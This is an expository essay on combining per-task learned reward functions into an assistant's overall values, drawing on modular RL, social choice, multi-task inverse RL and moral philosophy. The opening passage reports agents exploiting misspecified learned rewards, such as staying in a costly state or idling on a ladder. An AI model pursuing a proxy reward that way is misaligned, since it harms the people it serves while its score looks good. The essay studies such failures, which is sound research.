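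Even a small error of this kind can be disastrous. In the paper's main example, an agent waits in an ordinary state that gives 0 points, passes through an unpleasant state that gives −1 point, and reaches a goal worth $M$ points, then starts again. At each step of waiting, it has a small chance of being able to move on. Let $M = 100$ and let the chance be 1 in 100. A full round then takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the learned reward gives the unpleasant state 5 points because it leads to the goal. Repeating the full round earns $105/102 \approx 1.03$ learned points per step, whereas staying in the unpleasant state earns 5. The agent therefore stays there and gets a true reward of −1 at every step, the lowest possible average.

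It is less clear how often this happens in practice. Marklund and colleagues give an example from the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent with a learned reward climbed a ladder on the way to a key and stayed on the top rung. But their theorem about small errors covers only the three-state example, and they expect their exact definition of the error to be too strict for real settings.

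Adding the rewards in a library can also count the same value twice, even when each reward produces sensible behaviour in its own task. Suppose the shopping reward and the cooking reward each give 4 points for having food in the house, because the people who demonstrated both tasks made sure there was some. The resident wants the food only so that she can eat, and to her that is worth 4 points in total. Sitting with her for the afternoon is worth 6. The assistant should sit with her, but the sum gives 8 points to restocking the kitchen, so it goes to the shop.

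Changing the weights doesn't fix this. Halving both rewards would bring the food back to 4 points, but would also halve everything else in them, such as not overspending and not burning the dinner. The makers could store the shared item once, as they would with safety, if they recognised it, but it is hard to recognise if one reward is for a full pantry and the other for ingredients within reach.

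### Adding modules with different scales

Simpkins and Isbell (2019), in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when rewards with different scales are combined. They used a simulated rabbit on a small grid, with one module that learns to find food and another that learns to avoid a wolf. The standard method adds the modules' Q-values and takes the action with the highest total. When Simpkins and Isbell multiplied the wolf module's reward by 10, as if a different programmer had written it, the rabbit settled at a lower score than before, although each module's task was the same.

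*Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language* (Simpkins, 2017) works through a case in which the food reward is ten times too large. The food is to the right, and the wolf stands between it and the rabbit.

| Move | Food | Wolf | Sum | Food × 10 | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.62 | 0.95 | 1.57 | 6.2 | 7.15 |
| Right | 0.80 | −0.40 | 0.40 | 8.0 | 7.60 |

(The thesis gives 1.67 for the first sum because of an arithmetic error.) With the original rewards, the rabbit moves left and survives. With the larger food reward, it moves right and the wolf eats it. Any multiplier above 7.5 has this effect. Testing the food module alone would not reveal the mistake, because the module ranks right above left in both versions.

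### Why no rule can recover the scale

A cleverer combination rule might be expected to cope with mismatched scales. Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, argued that none can do so perfectly. They treated the modules as a society that has to choose one action together. As Simpkins and Isbell report the argument, a good rule should meet five conditions:

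- *Universality.* It works for any set of modules.
- *Unanimity.* If every module ranks an action first, the agent takes it.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* Whether mopping ranks above cooking doesn't depend on whether laundry is also possible.
- *Scale invariance.* Rescaling one module's Q-values doesn't change the choice.
- *Non-dictatorship.* No single module always gets its way.

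If there are three or more actions, no rule meets all five. The reasoning goes as follows.

By independence, the order of two actions, such as mopping and cooking, can depend only on the Q-values that the modules give to those two actions. Suppose one module gives mopping 1 and cooking 5, and another version of the same module gives them 100 and 101. Multiplying the first pair by 0.25 and adding 99.75 produces the second pair. If such changes of scale must not affect the choice, the rule has to treat both versions alike, so it can use only the ranking of cooking above mopping and not the size of the gap, which is 4 in one version and 1 in the other.

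The rule is now a voting system that uses only each module's ranking. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem that limits such systems. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023), which applies the theorem to AI systems trained on many people's feedback, states it this way: with three or more alternatives, any rule that satisfies unanimity, independence and transitivity must be dictatorial. Transitivity means that if cooking beats mopping and mopping beats laundry, then cooking beats laundry.

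A rule such as majority voting can fail to identify a best action. Suppose one module ranks cooking above mopping above laundry, a second ranks mopping above laundry above cooking, and a third ranks laundry above cooking above mopping. Two of the three rank cooking above mopping, two rank mopping above laundry, and two rank laundry above cooking. Whatever the agent does, a majority of its modules ranks something else higher. This kind of cycle can't occur with only two actions.

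The argument depends on being able to add an arbitrary constant to a module's Q-values, as well as change their unit. If only the unit were arbitrary and every Q-value were positive, the agent could multiply Q-values together instead of adding them. Suppose one module gives mopping 1 and comforting 4, and another gives mopping 4 and comforting 2. The products are 4 and 8, so the agent comforts, and it would still comfort if the first module's values were ten times larger. But if we add 10 to both of the first module's values, the products become 44 and 28, so it mops. Potential shaping adds this kind of constant, which can't be detected from behaviour within a task.

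The theorem shows that no rule can reconstruct a common scale for a person's values from separate modules whose units and zero points are arbitrary. Such a scale may still exist, but making good trade-offs requires information from outside the modules.

### A chooser with its own reward

Bhat and colleagues proposed giving up non-dictatorship and putting a "benevolent dictator" in charge of the modules, but they didn't specify how it should choose. Simpkins and Isbell built one that is itself a reinforcement learner, whose actions are "let the food module decide" and "let the wolf module decide". Its own reward is 1 for finding food, 0.5 for a step on which the rabbit avoids the wolf but finds no food, and 0 for meeting the wolf. Since it doesn't use the modules' Q-values, multiplying one module's reward by 10 didn't lower its performance.

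This solves the programming problem of reusing modules that different people wrote. It is weaker evidence that task rewards can add up to overall values. Simpkins and Isbell compared the methods using the same reward that the chooser was trained on, while the method that adds Q-values was not trained on it. A programmer also had to write into that reward how much food and safety matter relative to each other, which takes three numbers for a rabbit. For a household assistant, someone would have to do the same for cleaning, cooking and company, which is what the library was supposed to provide.

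The chooser can also be larger than the modules it chooses between. On a grid of 25 squares, the rabbit, wolf and food can be arranged in $25^3 = 15{,}625$ ways. A chooser that treats each arrangement separately and picks between two modules needs a table of 31,250 numbers. Each module ignores either the wolf or the food, so it needs values for four moves in only 625 situations, and the two modules together need 5,000 numbers. Simpkins and Isbell note that a chooser can save space by ignoring irrelevant features, though it may not be obvious which features are irrelevant. They also acknowledge that their agent can only take an action that one of its modules recommends, so it can't select the best compromise if no module recommends it.

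### Giving every task the same range

A simpler fix is to rescale each reward so that the worst outcome in its task scores 0 and the best scores 1. This removes any multiplier or added constant, but it also removes the difference in stakes between trivial and grave tasks.

Suppose that, on the resident's true scale, perfectly arranged cushions are worth 2 points, prompt help after a fall is worth 1,000, and help that comes after the assistant has finished the cushions is worth 600.

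| Plan | True total | Total after rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Help at once, ignore the cushions | 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Arrange the cushions, then help | 2 + 600 = 602 | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 |

After rescaling, the assistant leaves her on the floor while it arranges the cushions. Weights of 2 and 1,000 would correct this, but those are the numbers that rescaling removed.

The result also depends on which outcomes the makers happened to include. If they recorded care work during a quiet week, the worst outcome might be lukewarm tea, and the difference between lukewarm and hot tea would span the whole range from 0 to 1. If they later added a serious fall to the same task, that difference would shrink to almost nothing, and the assistant would start to neglect the tea in favour of the cushions.

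### Equal variance and votes

Philosophers face a similar problem when they are unsure which moral theory is right. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) turned some of the philosophers' proposals into learning algorithms. Each theory has its own reward and a credence, the probability that the theory is correct. Weighting the rewards by credence would give a theory measured in "micro-utils" a million times more influence than the same theory measured in "utils", so they want each theory's influence to depend on its credence and not on its units.

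One of their methods, variance voting, divides each theory's Q-values by how much they typically vary between actions. They tested it on versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will hit several people unless the agent throws a switch to send it towards one person instead. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed, while a rule-based theory counts only people the agent itself harms. The rule-based theory therefore gives throwing the switch −1 and doing nothing 0.

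Suppose both theories have equal credence and the trolley threatens 2 people half the time and 10 people the other half. The utilitarian Q-values have a typical spread of 3.2, and the rule-based ones have a spread of 0.5. When there are 10 people on the track, throwing the switch saves a net nine, so the utilitarian vote for it is $9/3.2 \approx 2.8$. The rule-based vote against it is $1/0.5 = 2$, so the agent throws the switch. When there are only 2 people, the utilitarian vote drops to 0.3 and the agent does nothing. Variance voting is sensitive to the stakes because it uses one spread for all decisions. Range scaling within each decision would lose this sensitivity.

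Ecoffet and Lehman then added a "doomsday" button that neither theory would ever press. It scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the rule-based one. In the example above, the spreads rise to about 140 and 4.5. With 10 people on the track, the utilitarian vote for the switch falls to 0.06 and the rule-based vote against it is 0.22, so the agent lets the trolley hit them. In their experiments too, doing nothing won in many situations where the switch had won before. A library would have this problem whenever its makers added a disaster to one task, because that task would then have less influence on every other decision.

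Their other method, Nash voting, gives each theory an equal budget of votes to spend over a series of decisions. The doomsday button did not affect Nash voting, but the method had other flaws. In a single trolley problem, the theory with more credence always won, however many people were on the track. When Ecoffet and Lehman added a middle option, Nash voting almost never chose it, whereas variance voting often did. They suspect that the impossibility results rule out any method without such flaws, so the best method may depend on the situation.

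These methods are a poor fit for household tasks. It makes sense to limit a moral theory's influence according to the probability that it is true, because it may be false. But cleaning and care aren't rival theories. The resident wants both, and certainty that she wants clean cushions doesn't determine how much they matter to her. Without credences to use as weights, the makers must either give every task equal influence or choose the weights themselves, which requires the exchange rates they lack.

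### Asking the resident

Comparing rewards between tasks resembles the problem of comparing utilities between people. If one neighbour wants a late party and another wants to sleep, we can't tell from the choices each makes for themselves who would lose more. A third person can decide between them, but the decision depends partly on that person's own values.

The resemblance fails because the cleaning reward and the care reward belong to the same woman, who can say whether she would rather have a mopped floor or half an hour of company. Suppose the cleaning reward gives the mopped floor 3 points, the care reward gives the half hour of company 2 points, and she finds them equally good. The makers can then multiply the care reward by 1.5 and use both rewards together. Ecoffet and Lehman mention a similar approach for moral theories, in which researchers infer a common scale by asking people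 to score options or choose between actions.

If adding up rewards is appropriate and each reward is correct apart from its scale, putting ten tasks on one scale takes only nine comparisons between pairs of tasks. There are 45 pairs, so the other 36 comparisons can serve as checks. For example, if a point of cooking is worth 2 points of care and a point of care is worth 1.5 points of cleaning, a point of cooking should be worth 3 points of cleaning. If the resident's answers imply 5, she may have made a mistake, or there may be no fixed exchange rate.

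A person asked to compare two tasks may give unreliable answers. Online workers asked for different pay for the same decoding depending on how the choice was worded, even though researchers could question each of them directly. Sometimes a person may have no answer at all. But asking her at least produces evidence of how she weighs one task against another. Recordings of one task at a time don't contain that evidence unless the tasks share something, such as walking distance, that can serve as a common measure.

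## Do rewards learned in some tasks carry over to others?

In *Modeling sensory-motor decisions in natural behavior*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) tested whether a common measure can link rewards from different tasks. They fitted rewards to the behavior of people walking through a virtual room with two goals at a time, combined those rewards, and compared the result with rewards fitted when the same people pursued three goals at once.

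### Two goals, then three

Twenty-five students wore headsets that showed a room of 8.5 by 7.3 metres, with a grey path across the floor, 12 blue spheres (targets) and 12 red cubes (obstacles). They crossed the room four times under each of four instructions: follow the path, follow it and avoid the obstacles, follow it and collect the targets, or do all three. The layout was new each time, and the students were not paid. Hitting a target played a fanfare and hitting an obstacle played a buzzer, but objects that the instruction didn't mention made only a soft pop when hit.

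In the model, each goal has its own reward $r$ and discount factor $\gamma$, and an object at distance $d$ adds $r\gamma^d$ to the Q-value of a step. The Q-value is the sum of these amounts over all the objects and points along the path, and people are more likely to take steps with higher Q-values. Zhang and colleagues fitted the rewards and discount factors separately for each person under each instruction.

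They then took each person's obstacle reward from the path-and-obstacle condition and the target reward from the path-and-target condition, and averaged the two path rewards. After rescaling so that the three numbers add up to 1, the averages across the 25 students were:

| | Target | Obstacle (size of penalty) | Path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined from the two-goal conditions | 0.177 | 0.415 | 0.408 |
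| Fitted with all three goals | 0.180 | 0.422 | 0.398 |

All three differences are smaller than the standard errors, which run from 0.017 to 0.031. The discount factors also matched to within about 0.01.

The two-goal conditions can be combined because the students followed the path in both, although neither condition's instructions covered both targets and obstacles. Relative to the path, one condition gives the value of an obstacle and the other gives the value of a target. Dividing the first value by the second gives about 2.3 targets per obstacle, the same ratio as when all three goals applied. Averaging the two path rewards is harmless only if they were already similar. If one had been twice the other, Zhang and colleagues would have had to rescale one condition first.

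Even here, a single exchange rate between obstacles and targets is not enough, because an obstacle's influence fades faster with distance than a target's. Their discount factors are about 0.68 and 0.77, respectively. If the model measures distance in its 57 cm grid squares, an obstacle matters about twice as much as a target when both are one square away, but they matter equally at seven squares, or 4 metres.

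Rewards for goals outside the instructions did not carry over. The students avoided obstacles to some extent even when they had no instruction to, perhaps from habit, but the rewards fitted to such goals changed from one condition to another. Zhang and colleagues knew which goals mattered because they had assigned them, but someone building a library from recordings may not know. For example, a program could fit a cat-avoidance reward to a recording of a person stepping around a cat while cooking, but that reward might be wrong for every other task.

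Assigning the goals also makes the result harder to interpret. Nobody has a prior attachment to blue spheres, so the stable numbers may measure how strongly students follow an instruction. Individual students' rewards could also have shifted in opposite directions and cancelled out in the averages. The three-goal condition always came last, although Zhang and colleagues report no obvious effect of order in an experiment that varied it. The model's predictions of individual steps were rough. With all three goals, the predicted direction differed from the student's by 28 degrees on average, compared with 51 degrees for a standard method without separate goals.

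More importantly, the last condition contained no new goal, so the experiment doesn't test whether rewards learned for some tasks, such as cooking and cleaning, help with a new one, such as laundry. It is good evidence that people can recombine familiar goals without changing their relative weights, at least for a few minutes in a quiet room.

### One reward for each environment

Engineers who write rewards by hand have a related problem. They adjust the reward until a robot behaves well in one room, then find that it now misbehaves in another. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, let people write a separate reward for each environment and then inferred one reward from all of them.

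Suppose a designer wants a robot arm to keep away from a vase. In one room she gives the vase a weight of 10, but any weight above 4 would have produced the same movement. In another room she gives it a weight of 5, but anything from 2 to 6 would have worked. The average of her two weights, 7.5, fails in the second room, while any weight between 4 and 6 works in both.

Ratner and colleagues' method finds such a compromise by treating each reward as evidence about the behaviour the designer wanted, rather than as a measurement of her values. If she wrote the weights $\tilde\theta_i$ for environment $M_i$, and $\xi_i$ is the movement they produce there, then the method assumes

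$$P(\tilde\theta_i \mid \theta, M_i) \propto \exp\big(\beta R(\xi_i;\theta)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ is a candidate for the common reward, $R(\xi_i;\theta)$ is how well the movement scores on it, and $\beta$ is how reliably she designs. A candidate becomes more probable if the movements in all the environments score well on it compared with the movements other weights would have produced. The robot then plans with the probability-weighted average of the candidates.

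In one study, 30 people used sliders to set the rewards for different kinds of terrain in five small grid worlds. In another, 60 people set four weights for a simulated robot arm, for its distance from a person's head, the person's torso, a vase and a table. Everyone tried both the new process, writing a separate reward for each environment, and the usual one, writing a single reward that has to work in all of them. Ratner and colleagues measured regret, which is how much true reward the robot loses compared with the best possible plan. On average, writing separate rewards took 51.4% less time and led to 69.8% less regret in new environments. People also found it much easier.

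The advantage of separate design depended on how many features each environment contained. In a further study with five types of terrain, separate design did better when each environment contained three or four types, but the two methods did about equally well when each contained two or all five. With all five, the designer has to weigh every type against the others in every environment, so dividing up the work doesn't simplify it. With two, each environment involves only one trade-off, which is easy enough with either method.

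Household tasks resemble these partial environments because each involves some of the things a resident cares about, but the tasks may not overlap enough. If every environment has three of the five features, any two environments share at least one feature, which can link their scales as the path did for the students. With hundreds of features and only a few in each task, many pairs of tasks will share none.

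Ratner and colleagues also showed participants the desired movement and asked for a reward that would produce it, so that there would be a correct answer to compare against. Participants didn't have to work out what they wanted, so the savings apply to people who can already recognise the right behaviour. All the environments posed versions of the same job, so the common reward was known to exist before anyone looked for it.

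### The same person in every task

A reward can also carry over because part of it is the same in every task. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) describes a person who gets coffee, drives to work and talks to colleagues. Each activity has its own goal, but the person cares about health, money, and moral and legal principles in all of them. In the paper's model, the person maximises $\theta_\star + R$. The machine knows $R$, the reward for the current task, but has to learn $\theta_\star$, the person's own reward, which is the same in every task.

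Knowing $R$ lets us measure $\theta_\star$ in definite units, which we can't do from recordings of a single task. Suppose that sitting by an open window is worth 0.3 to the resident at each step, on a scale from −1 to 1, and that she can either stay there or move to a chair worth 0. In the first task, there is no penalty for staying. She stays, so the window is worth at least 0. In the second task, the penalty for staying is 0.5 and she leaves, so the window is worth at most 0.5. In the third, the penalty is 0.25 and she stays, so the window is worth between 0.25 and 0.5.

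Each demonstration halves the remaining range. After $k$ demonstrations, the midpoint is within $2^{-k}$ of the true value, so an accuracy of 0.01 takes 7 demonstrations and 0.001 takes 10. The number grows in proportion to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error. It doesn't depend on the number of states, because Amin and colleagues assume that each demonstration shows what the person would do from every starting point, so the search can run for all states at once. Only a constant added to every state's reward remains undetermined, and it never affects behaviour.

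This is the best theoretical answer to the problem of arbitrary units, but it assumes that the person takes each task's reward at face value. Suppose the resident gives full weight to the points an engineer assigns to cooking, but only half weight to the points for cleaning. A search that used cooking tasks would give the window a value of 0.3, and one that used cleaning tasks would give it 0.6. The machine must also be able to set any task, including one where the only choice is whether to sit forever by a window or in a chair.

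*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) relaxes that last requirement. Its method chooses from a given set of environments in which actions have different effects. It first tries each one to get a rough estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations where they should reduce its uncertainty most. The guaranteed rate of learning doesn't depend on the number of environments available, and in experiments the method needed significantly fewer demonstrations.

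A household assistant usually cannot choose its tasks. For this case, Amin and colleagues let the machine propose a policy for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal loses more than $\varepsilon$. The machine encloses all the rewards that might still be right in an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere with one dimension for each of the $d$ numbers in $\theta_\star$, and bases its proposals on the reward at the centre. Each correction rules out everything on one side of a cut through the centre, and the machine then draws the smallest ellipsoid around what is left.

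The number of mistakes is at most

$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon},$$

which is of order $d^2\log(d/\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, this allows about 1,570 mistakes for a reward with 10 numbers and about 168,000 for one with 100. These are worst-case limits, and ordinary tasks could be much kinder. But Amin and colleagues also proved that when an adversary picks the tasks, no method can avoid a number of mistakes that grows in proportion to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$.

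A machine can make few mistakes without having learned the person's values. If the resident wants the same breakfast every day, the assistant can copy her first demonstration and never make another mistake. It could work for a year without a complaint and still have most of $\theta_\star$ wrong, and the errors would show only when a different kind of task came up.

### Learning common sense from many tasks

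Amin and colleagues proved theorems about a shared reward, and Glazer and colleagues tried to learn one using a simulated robot arm that does jobs such as closing a drawer or pushing a coffee machine's button. They gave their expert programs one of two "common-sense" rules: move the gripper at a certain speed, or keep the overall size of each action near a certain value. They gave the learner the reward for each job, and it had to infer the rule from the experts' demonstrations.

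When Glazer and colleagues used a reward learned from a single job to train a new program from scratch on the same job, the program didn't acquire the right speed. This failure was easy to miss because the original learner had copied the expert's speed well during training. The correlation between the learned reward and the true one was only 0.18.

The likely cause is the training method, in which the reward is trained to distinguish the expert's movements from the learner's while the learner tries to make them indistinguishable. Such a reward only has to correct the learner's current errors, so by the end it may be useless for training a new learner from scratch. A library's makers could end up with such rewards if they judged each one by how well a robot behaved while the two were trained together.

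Demonstrations of the same job with five different targets, such as five drawer positions, helped somewhat. New programs reached 82 to 93% of the desired speed on the same job with a new target, but only 20 to 50% on a different job. The reward had become tied to the job, although the speed rule doesn't depend on the job.

Training on several different jobs finally produced a reward that carried over to a new one. On a job left out of training, a program with the learned reward moved at a speed of 0.69, compared with 0.81 for the expert and 0.32 for a program with no common-sense reward. The program with the learned reward still completed the job 98.9% of the time, and the learned reward's correlation with the true reward rose to 0.88. Splitting the reward in two was essential. When Glazer and colleagues had a program learn each job's reward as a whole, its speed was 0.11 and its success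 rate 67.5%, even though it had seen demonstrations of the test job.

Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, found a similar benefit for constraints, which are rules about what a robot must never do. They reason that if an expert passes up behaviour that would bring more task reward, that behaviour is probably forbidden. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, had already used this idea, searching for more efficient routes that a safe demonstrator could have taken but didn't.

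The risk is that a program forbids everything the expert happened not to do. Someone making toast never opens the dishwasher, so a program trained only on recordings of toast-making might classify opening it as dangerous. Recordings of someone washing up would correct this.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The robot could pass through the walls, but the experts who demonstrated the tasks knew not to. Each of the ten tasks had a different route. A program that learned from one task inferred walls that didn't exist and would have blocked more than half of the other tasks. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then combining them, by averaging or taking the maximum, didn't work either. When a single constraint had to fit the demonstrations from all ten tasks, the program recovered approximately the right walls.

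This is a problem for the simplest kind of library, in which engineers learn each reward separately and combine them at the end. Taking the maximum of the learned constraints keeps every false wall learned by any of the ten programs. Averaging can fail because nine programs whose training data never showed anyone using a corridor outweigh the one whose data did. Engineers can't tell from the learned constraints alone which places an expert deliberately avoided and which places nobody had a reason to visit.

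Having many tasks doesn't guarantee that a robot learns the right constraint. Kim and colleagues' proof that the constraint can be identified exactly requires as many distinct expert policies as there are combinations of state and action, and the constraint must reduce the expert's reward in each policy. Even a grid of 25 squares with four moves has 100 combinations. They also prove the more practical result that, with enough training tasks, a robot will be about as safe as the experts on average over new tasks drawn from the same source. But the learned constraint can still fail in a rare task, such as getting the resident out during a fire, without changing the average much.

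Strict constraints also avoid the problem of exchange rates, but only by ruling out all trade-offs. Glazer and colleagues point out that a ban can't express a mild reluctance, such as not wanting to waste electricity but using it when necessary. Most of a resident's concerns are more like this reluctance than like the concern about the walls.

The values in these experiments are far simpler than the health, money and morality in Amin and colleagues' example. A single target number defines the speed rule, the rule about action size doesn't depend on the situation, and the walls of a maze stay in one place. Courtesy is much harder, because it may require the assistant to sit with the resident one evening and leave her alone the next. If a fixed speed is difficult to learn from one kind of job, courtesy will probably need a far greater variety of examples, and these experiments don't show how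 many.

### Building rewards from shared components

A weaker assumption is that rewards for different tasks resemble each other without having an identical part. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011), in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that each task's reward comes from a common probability distribution, which a program can estimate from all the demonstrations together. The same mathematics applies to one person doing different tasks and to several people with different tastes doing the same task.

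In *Meta Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Maximum Reward Sharing for Human Motion Analysis*, Li and Burdick (2017) focused on one person, who they assumed has a baseline reward for every state and changes it as little as possible to suit each task. They simulated route planning over hilly ground, where the true penalty for crossing the terrain was the same for every destination. In these simulations, sharing a baseline across tasks made the learned rewards significantly more accurate.

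The results with people were much weaker than those in the simulations. Li and Burdick recorded six patients with spinal cord injuries as they leaned in directions that a physician called out. The correlations between the learned rewards and the ideal rewards for those directions ranged from −0.39 to 0.50, and many were negative. These correlations may be weak evidence about the patients' values, since the ideal rewards assume that the patients could lean where they meant to.

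In 2018, Mendez, Shivkumar and Eaton, in *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a structure that comes closer to a growing library. A robot learns to load the dishwasher and later to set the table, and both tasks involve not breaking glasses. If $\theta^{(t)}$ is the list of weights in the reward for task $t$, they write

$$\theta^{(t)} = L\,s^{(t)},$$

where the columns of $L$ are components shared by all tasks and $s^{(t)}$ contains the amount of each component that task $t$ uses. The method favours solutions in which most of these amounts are zero. Setting the table can then improve the reward for loading the dishwasher, because it improves the components that both use.

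Learning a new task can also make an earlier reward worse, because changing a component changes every older reward that contains it. Mendez and colleagues therefore recalculate how much of each component an old task's reward contains before the robot performs that task again. This takes little computation because it doesn't require learning the reward from scratch.

The components may not each correspond to one of a person's underlying values, such as safety or tidiness, because the demonstrations don't determine them uniquely. Doubling a component and halving the amount of it in every task gives exactly the same rewards, and replacing two components with suitable mixtures of them can too. The preference for zeros narrows the choice, but it favors compact descriptions, and the most compact description of someone's chores may not match what she cares about.

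Later methods mostly used shared structure to describe differences between people. Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Lifelong Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, combined a common reward for a task with separate rewards for personal styles, such as topspin and slice in table tennis. In a simulation with 100 demonstrations, about eleven styles were enough to represent them all, because the program could describe most new demonstrations as mixtures of styles it already had. Amin and colleagues, by contrast, kept the person constant and varied the task.

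*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to many more people. One example is predicting how commuters will change their routes when a train line closes. Each commuter has a different reward, but the method builds all their choice patterns from a few shared components, so it does the slow part of the calculation once per component instead of once per person. With 128 people, it was up to 13 times faster than a comparable method that handled everyone separately, and doubling the number of people increased the running time by about 16%.

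A commuter who has never used a certain station provides no direct evidence about how she would behave there. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can still recover her reward from other people's choices, provided that the people who do use the station differ from each other in every way that the components allow. If they all care only about speed, the method can't learn from their choices there how someone who hates crowds would behave.

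The same approach could use one resident's household tasks in place of the commuters. If an assistant had already learned reward components from her cooking and cleaning, a few recordings of her doing the laundry might be enough to find the right mixture of them. But if she cares about not shrinking her jumpers, and nothing like that came up in the earlier tasks, no mixture of those components will include it. The assistant's makers could fill the gap with recordings from other households, but it would then treat her jumpers the way other people like theirs treated.

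## Do priorities between values change with the situation?

A library with a component for everything the resident cares about could still lead to bad choices if the importance of each component changes with the situation. On most evenings she may want company more than a clean kitchen, but not when her sister is about to arrive. Philosophers disagree about whether such changes are real or come from describing the situation too loosely. Economists have looked for similar changes in the insurance people buy.

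### Philosophical objections to constant weights

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica*, G. E. Moore (1903) argued that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. His example is being conscious of a beautiful object. The object has little or no value if nobody is conscious of it, and consciousness doesn't add a fixed amount, because some conscious experiences are worth almost nothing. Yet being conscious of something beautiful has great value. Moore called such a whole organic. In made-up numbers, the object might be worth 1, consciousness 0, and the two together 50.

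Moore held that a part has the same value in every whole, so the object does not become more valuable when somebody looks at it, and the extra 49 points belong to the combination. A library could therefore have the right value for each part and still miss most of the total.

Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, attacked the common method of testing whether a factor matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that factor. James Rachels had compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin for an inheritance, with Jones, who plans to do the same but finds the boy already drowning and just watches. Smith seems no worse than Jones, so Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Kagan objected that this method works only if a factor that matters at all makes a difference in every such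 pair. That assumes an act's moral status is the sum of separate contributions from each factor.

A small formula shows how the inference can fail. Suppose the wrongness of an act is

$$10m + 5k(1-m),$$

where $m$ is 1 if the agent acts from malice and $k$ is 1 if the agent kills rather than lets die. With malice, killing and letting die both score 10. Without malice, killing scores 5 and letting die scores 0. Anyone who compared only Smith and Jones would wrongly conclude that $k$ never matters.

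Recordings of people mopping an empty house could mislead a library's makers in the same way, since nobody was there to slip.

Jonathan Dancy's objection is more radical. Donnan (2008) contrasts it with atomism, the view that a feature that is a reason in one case must be a reason in every case, and must always count in the same direction. Dancy's alternative, holism, allows a feature to count for an act in one case and against it in another. In one of his examples, an author has already published two articles on a topic in a journal, which counts both for and against the editor accepting a third. At home, the resident being alone is a reason to join her if she is lonely and a reason to stay out if she wants peace.

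A feature can also stop mattering without switching between good and bad. Dancy's *Essentially Comparative Concepts* discusses a case from Derek Parfit in which a population of equally well-off people is joined by extra people whose lives are worth living but less good. Parfit called the resulting inequality a bad feature, but denied that it made the outcome worse.

Moore and Dancy disagree about where the value is, but the disagreement need not affect what an assistant does. Let $x$ be 1 if a feature is present and $y$ be 1 if the circumstance that changes its importance is present. Then

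$$ax + kxy = (a + ky)\,x.$$

On the left, as in Moore's account, the feature always contributes $a$ and the combination adds $k$. On the right, as in Dancy's, the feature's own weight changes from $a$ to $a + k$, which is negative if $k$ is below $-a$. Both formulas lead to the same acts, so an engineer doesn't need to decide which account is right, but still has to find $k$ and know that $y$ is the circumstance to look for.

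### Describing the feature more exactly

The usual reply to Dancy is that he has described only part of the reason. The author's two earlier articles show expertise, which always counts in favour of a third, and they took space from other topics, which always counts against it. Similarly, "the resident is by herself" can be replaced by "she is lonely" and "she has the peace she wants", each of which has a constant weight.

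How much this reply weakens the proposal depends on what the new features are like. Brown (2020) argues in *The Significance of Value Additivity* that whether values add up matters only when, roughly, parts and wholes can each exist independently. If a part never occurs by itself, its value is hard to check separately, and one can often pick a number that makes the sum correct. Task rewards are supposed to be parts that occur by themselves, since developers learn them from people doing one task. A feature such as "vacuuming while she sleeps on the evening after a visit" would make the sum correct, but no recording of ordinary vacuuming could supply its value.

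The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* describes a compromise by the philosopher W. D. Ross, who accepted general principles about what counts for or against an act but saw no use in looking for exceptionless principles about what to do overall. A library of reward functions built on this view would have reliable entries but no written rule for combining them, so someone would have to judge each case.

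Dancy also doubts the entries in such a library. Berker explains in *Particular Reasons* that particularists like Dancy consider the search for basic moral principles hopeless, even if one allows for 207 of them. Cullity points out in *Particularism and Moral Theory* that someone can deny that any finite list of conditions guarantees a correct verdict and still believe that some conditions always count in favour of an act.

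Even a finite list can be too long to be useful. Suppose a circumstance that changes the resident's priorities arises on one evening in 100. The makers would need recordings of about 300 evenings for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If it arises on one evening in 1,000, they would need about 3,000, or more than eight years of recordings. If many such circumstances matter to her, new recordings will keep adding entries, and the library will become a record of past evenings.

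The resident responds to new situations with a finite brain, so some finite procedure must produce her responses. Her friends can often guess what she will want, so other people can partly reproduce that procedure. But it need not be a list of features with constant weights, and her friends may be relying on their own similar reactions.

Makers can test a new description on cases they didn't use to write it. If they introduced "undisturbed sleep" to deal with vacuuming, they could use it to predict that she will also object to a noisy dishwasher and a late phone call. If a description fits only the evening that prompted it, the library still has the same problem, because the next unusual evening will need another new description.

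### What insurance choices show about people

Attitudes to financial risk are a good place to look for constant priorities, because standard economic models assume that each person has the same attitude to risk in every situation. In 2004 the aluminium company Alcoa introduced new benefits, and many employees had to make new choices. In *How General Are Risk Preferences?*, Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues (2012) studied six choices made by 12,752 of these employees. Five were about insurance: health, prescription drugs, dental care, and short-term and long-term disability. The sixth was what share of their contributions to put in the safest funds of their 401(k), an American retirement account.

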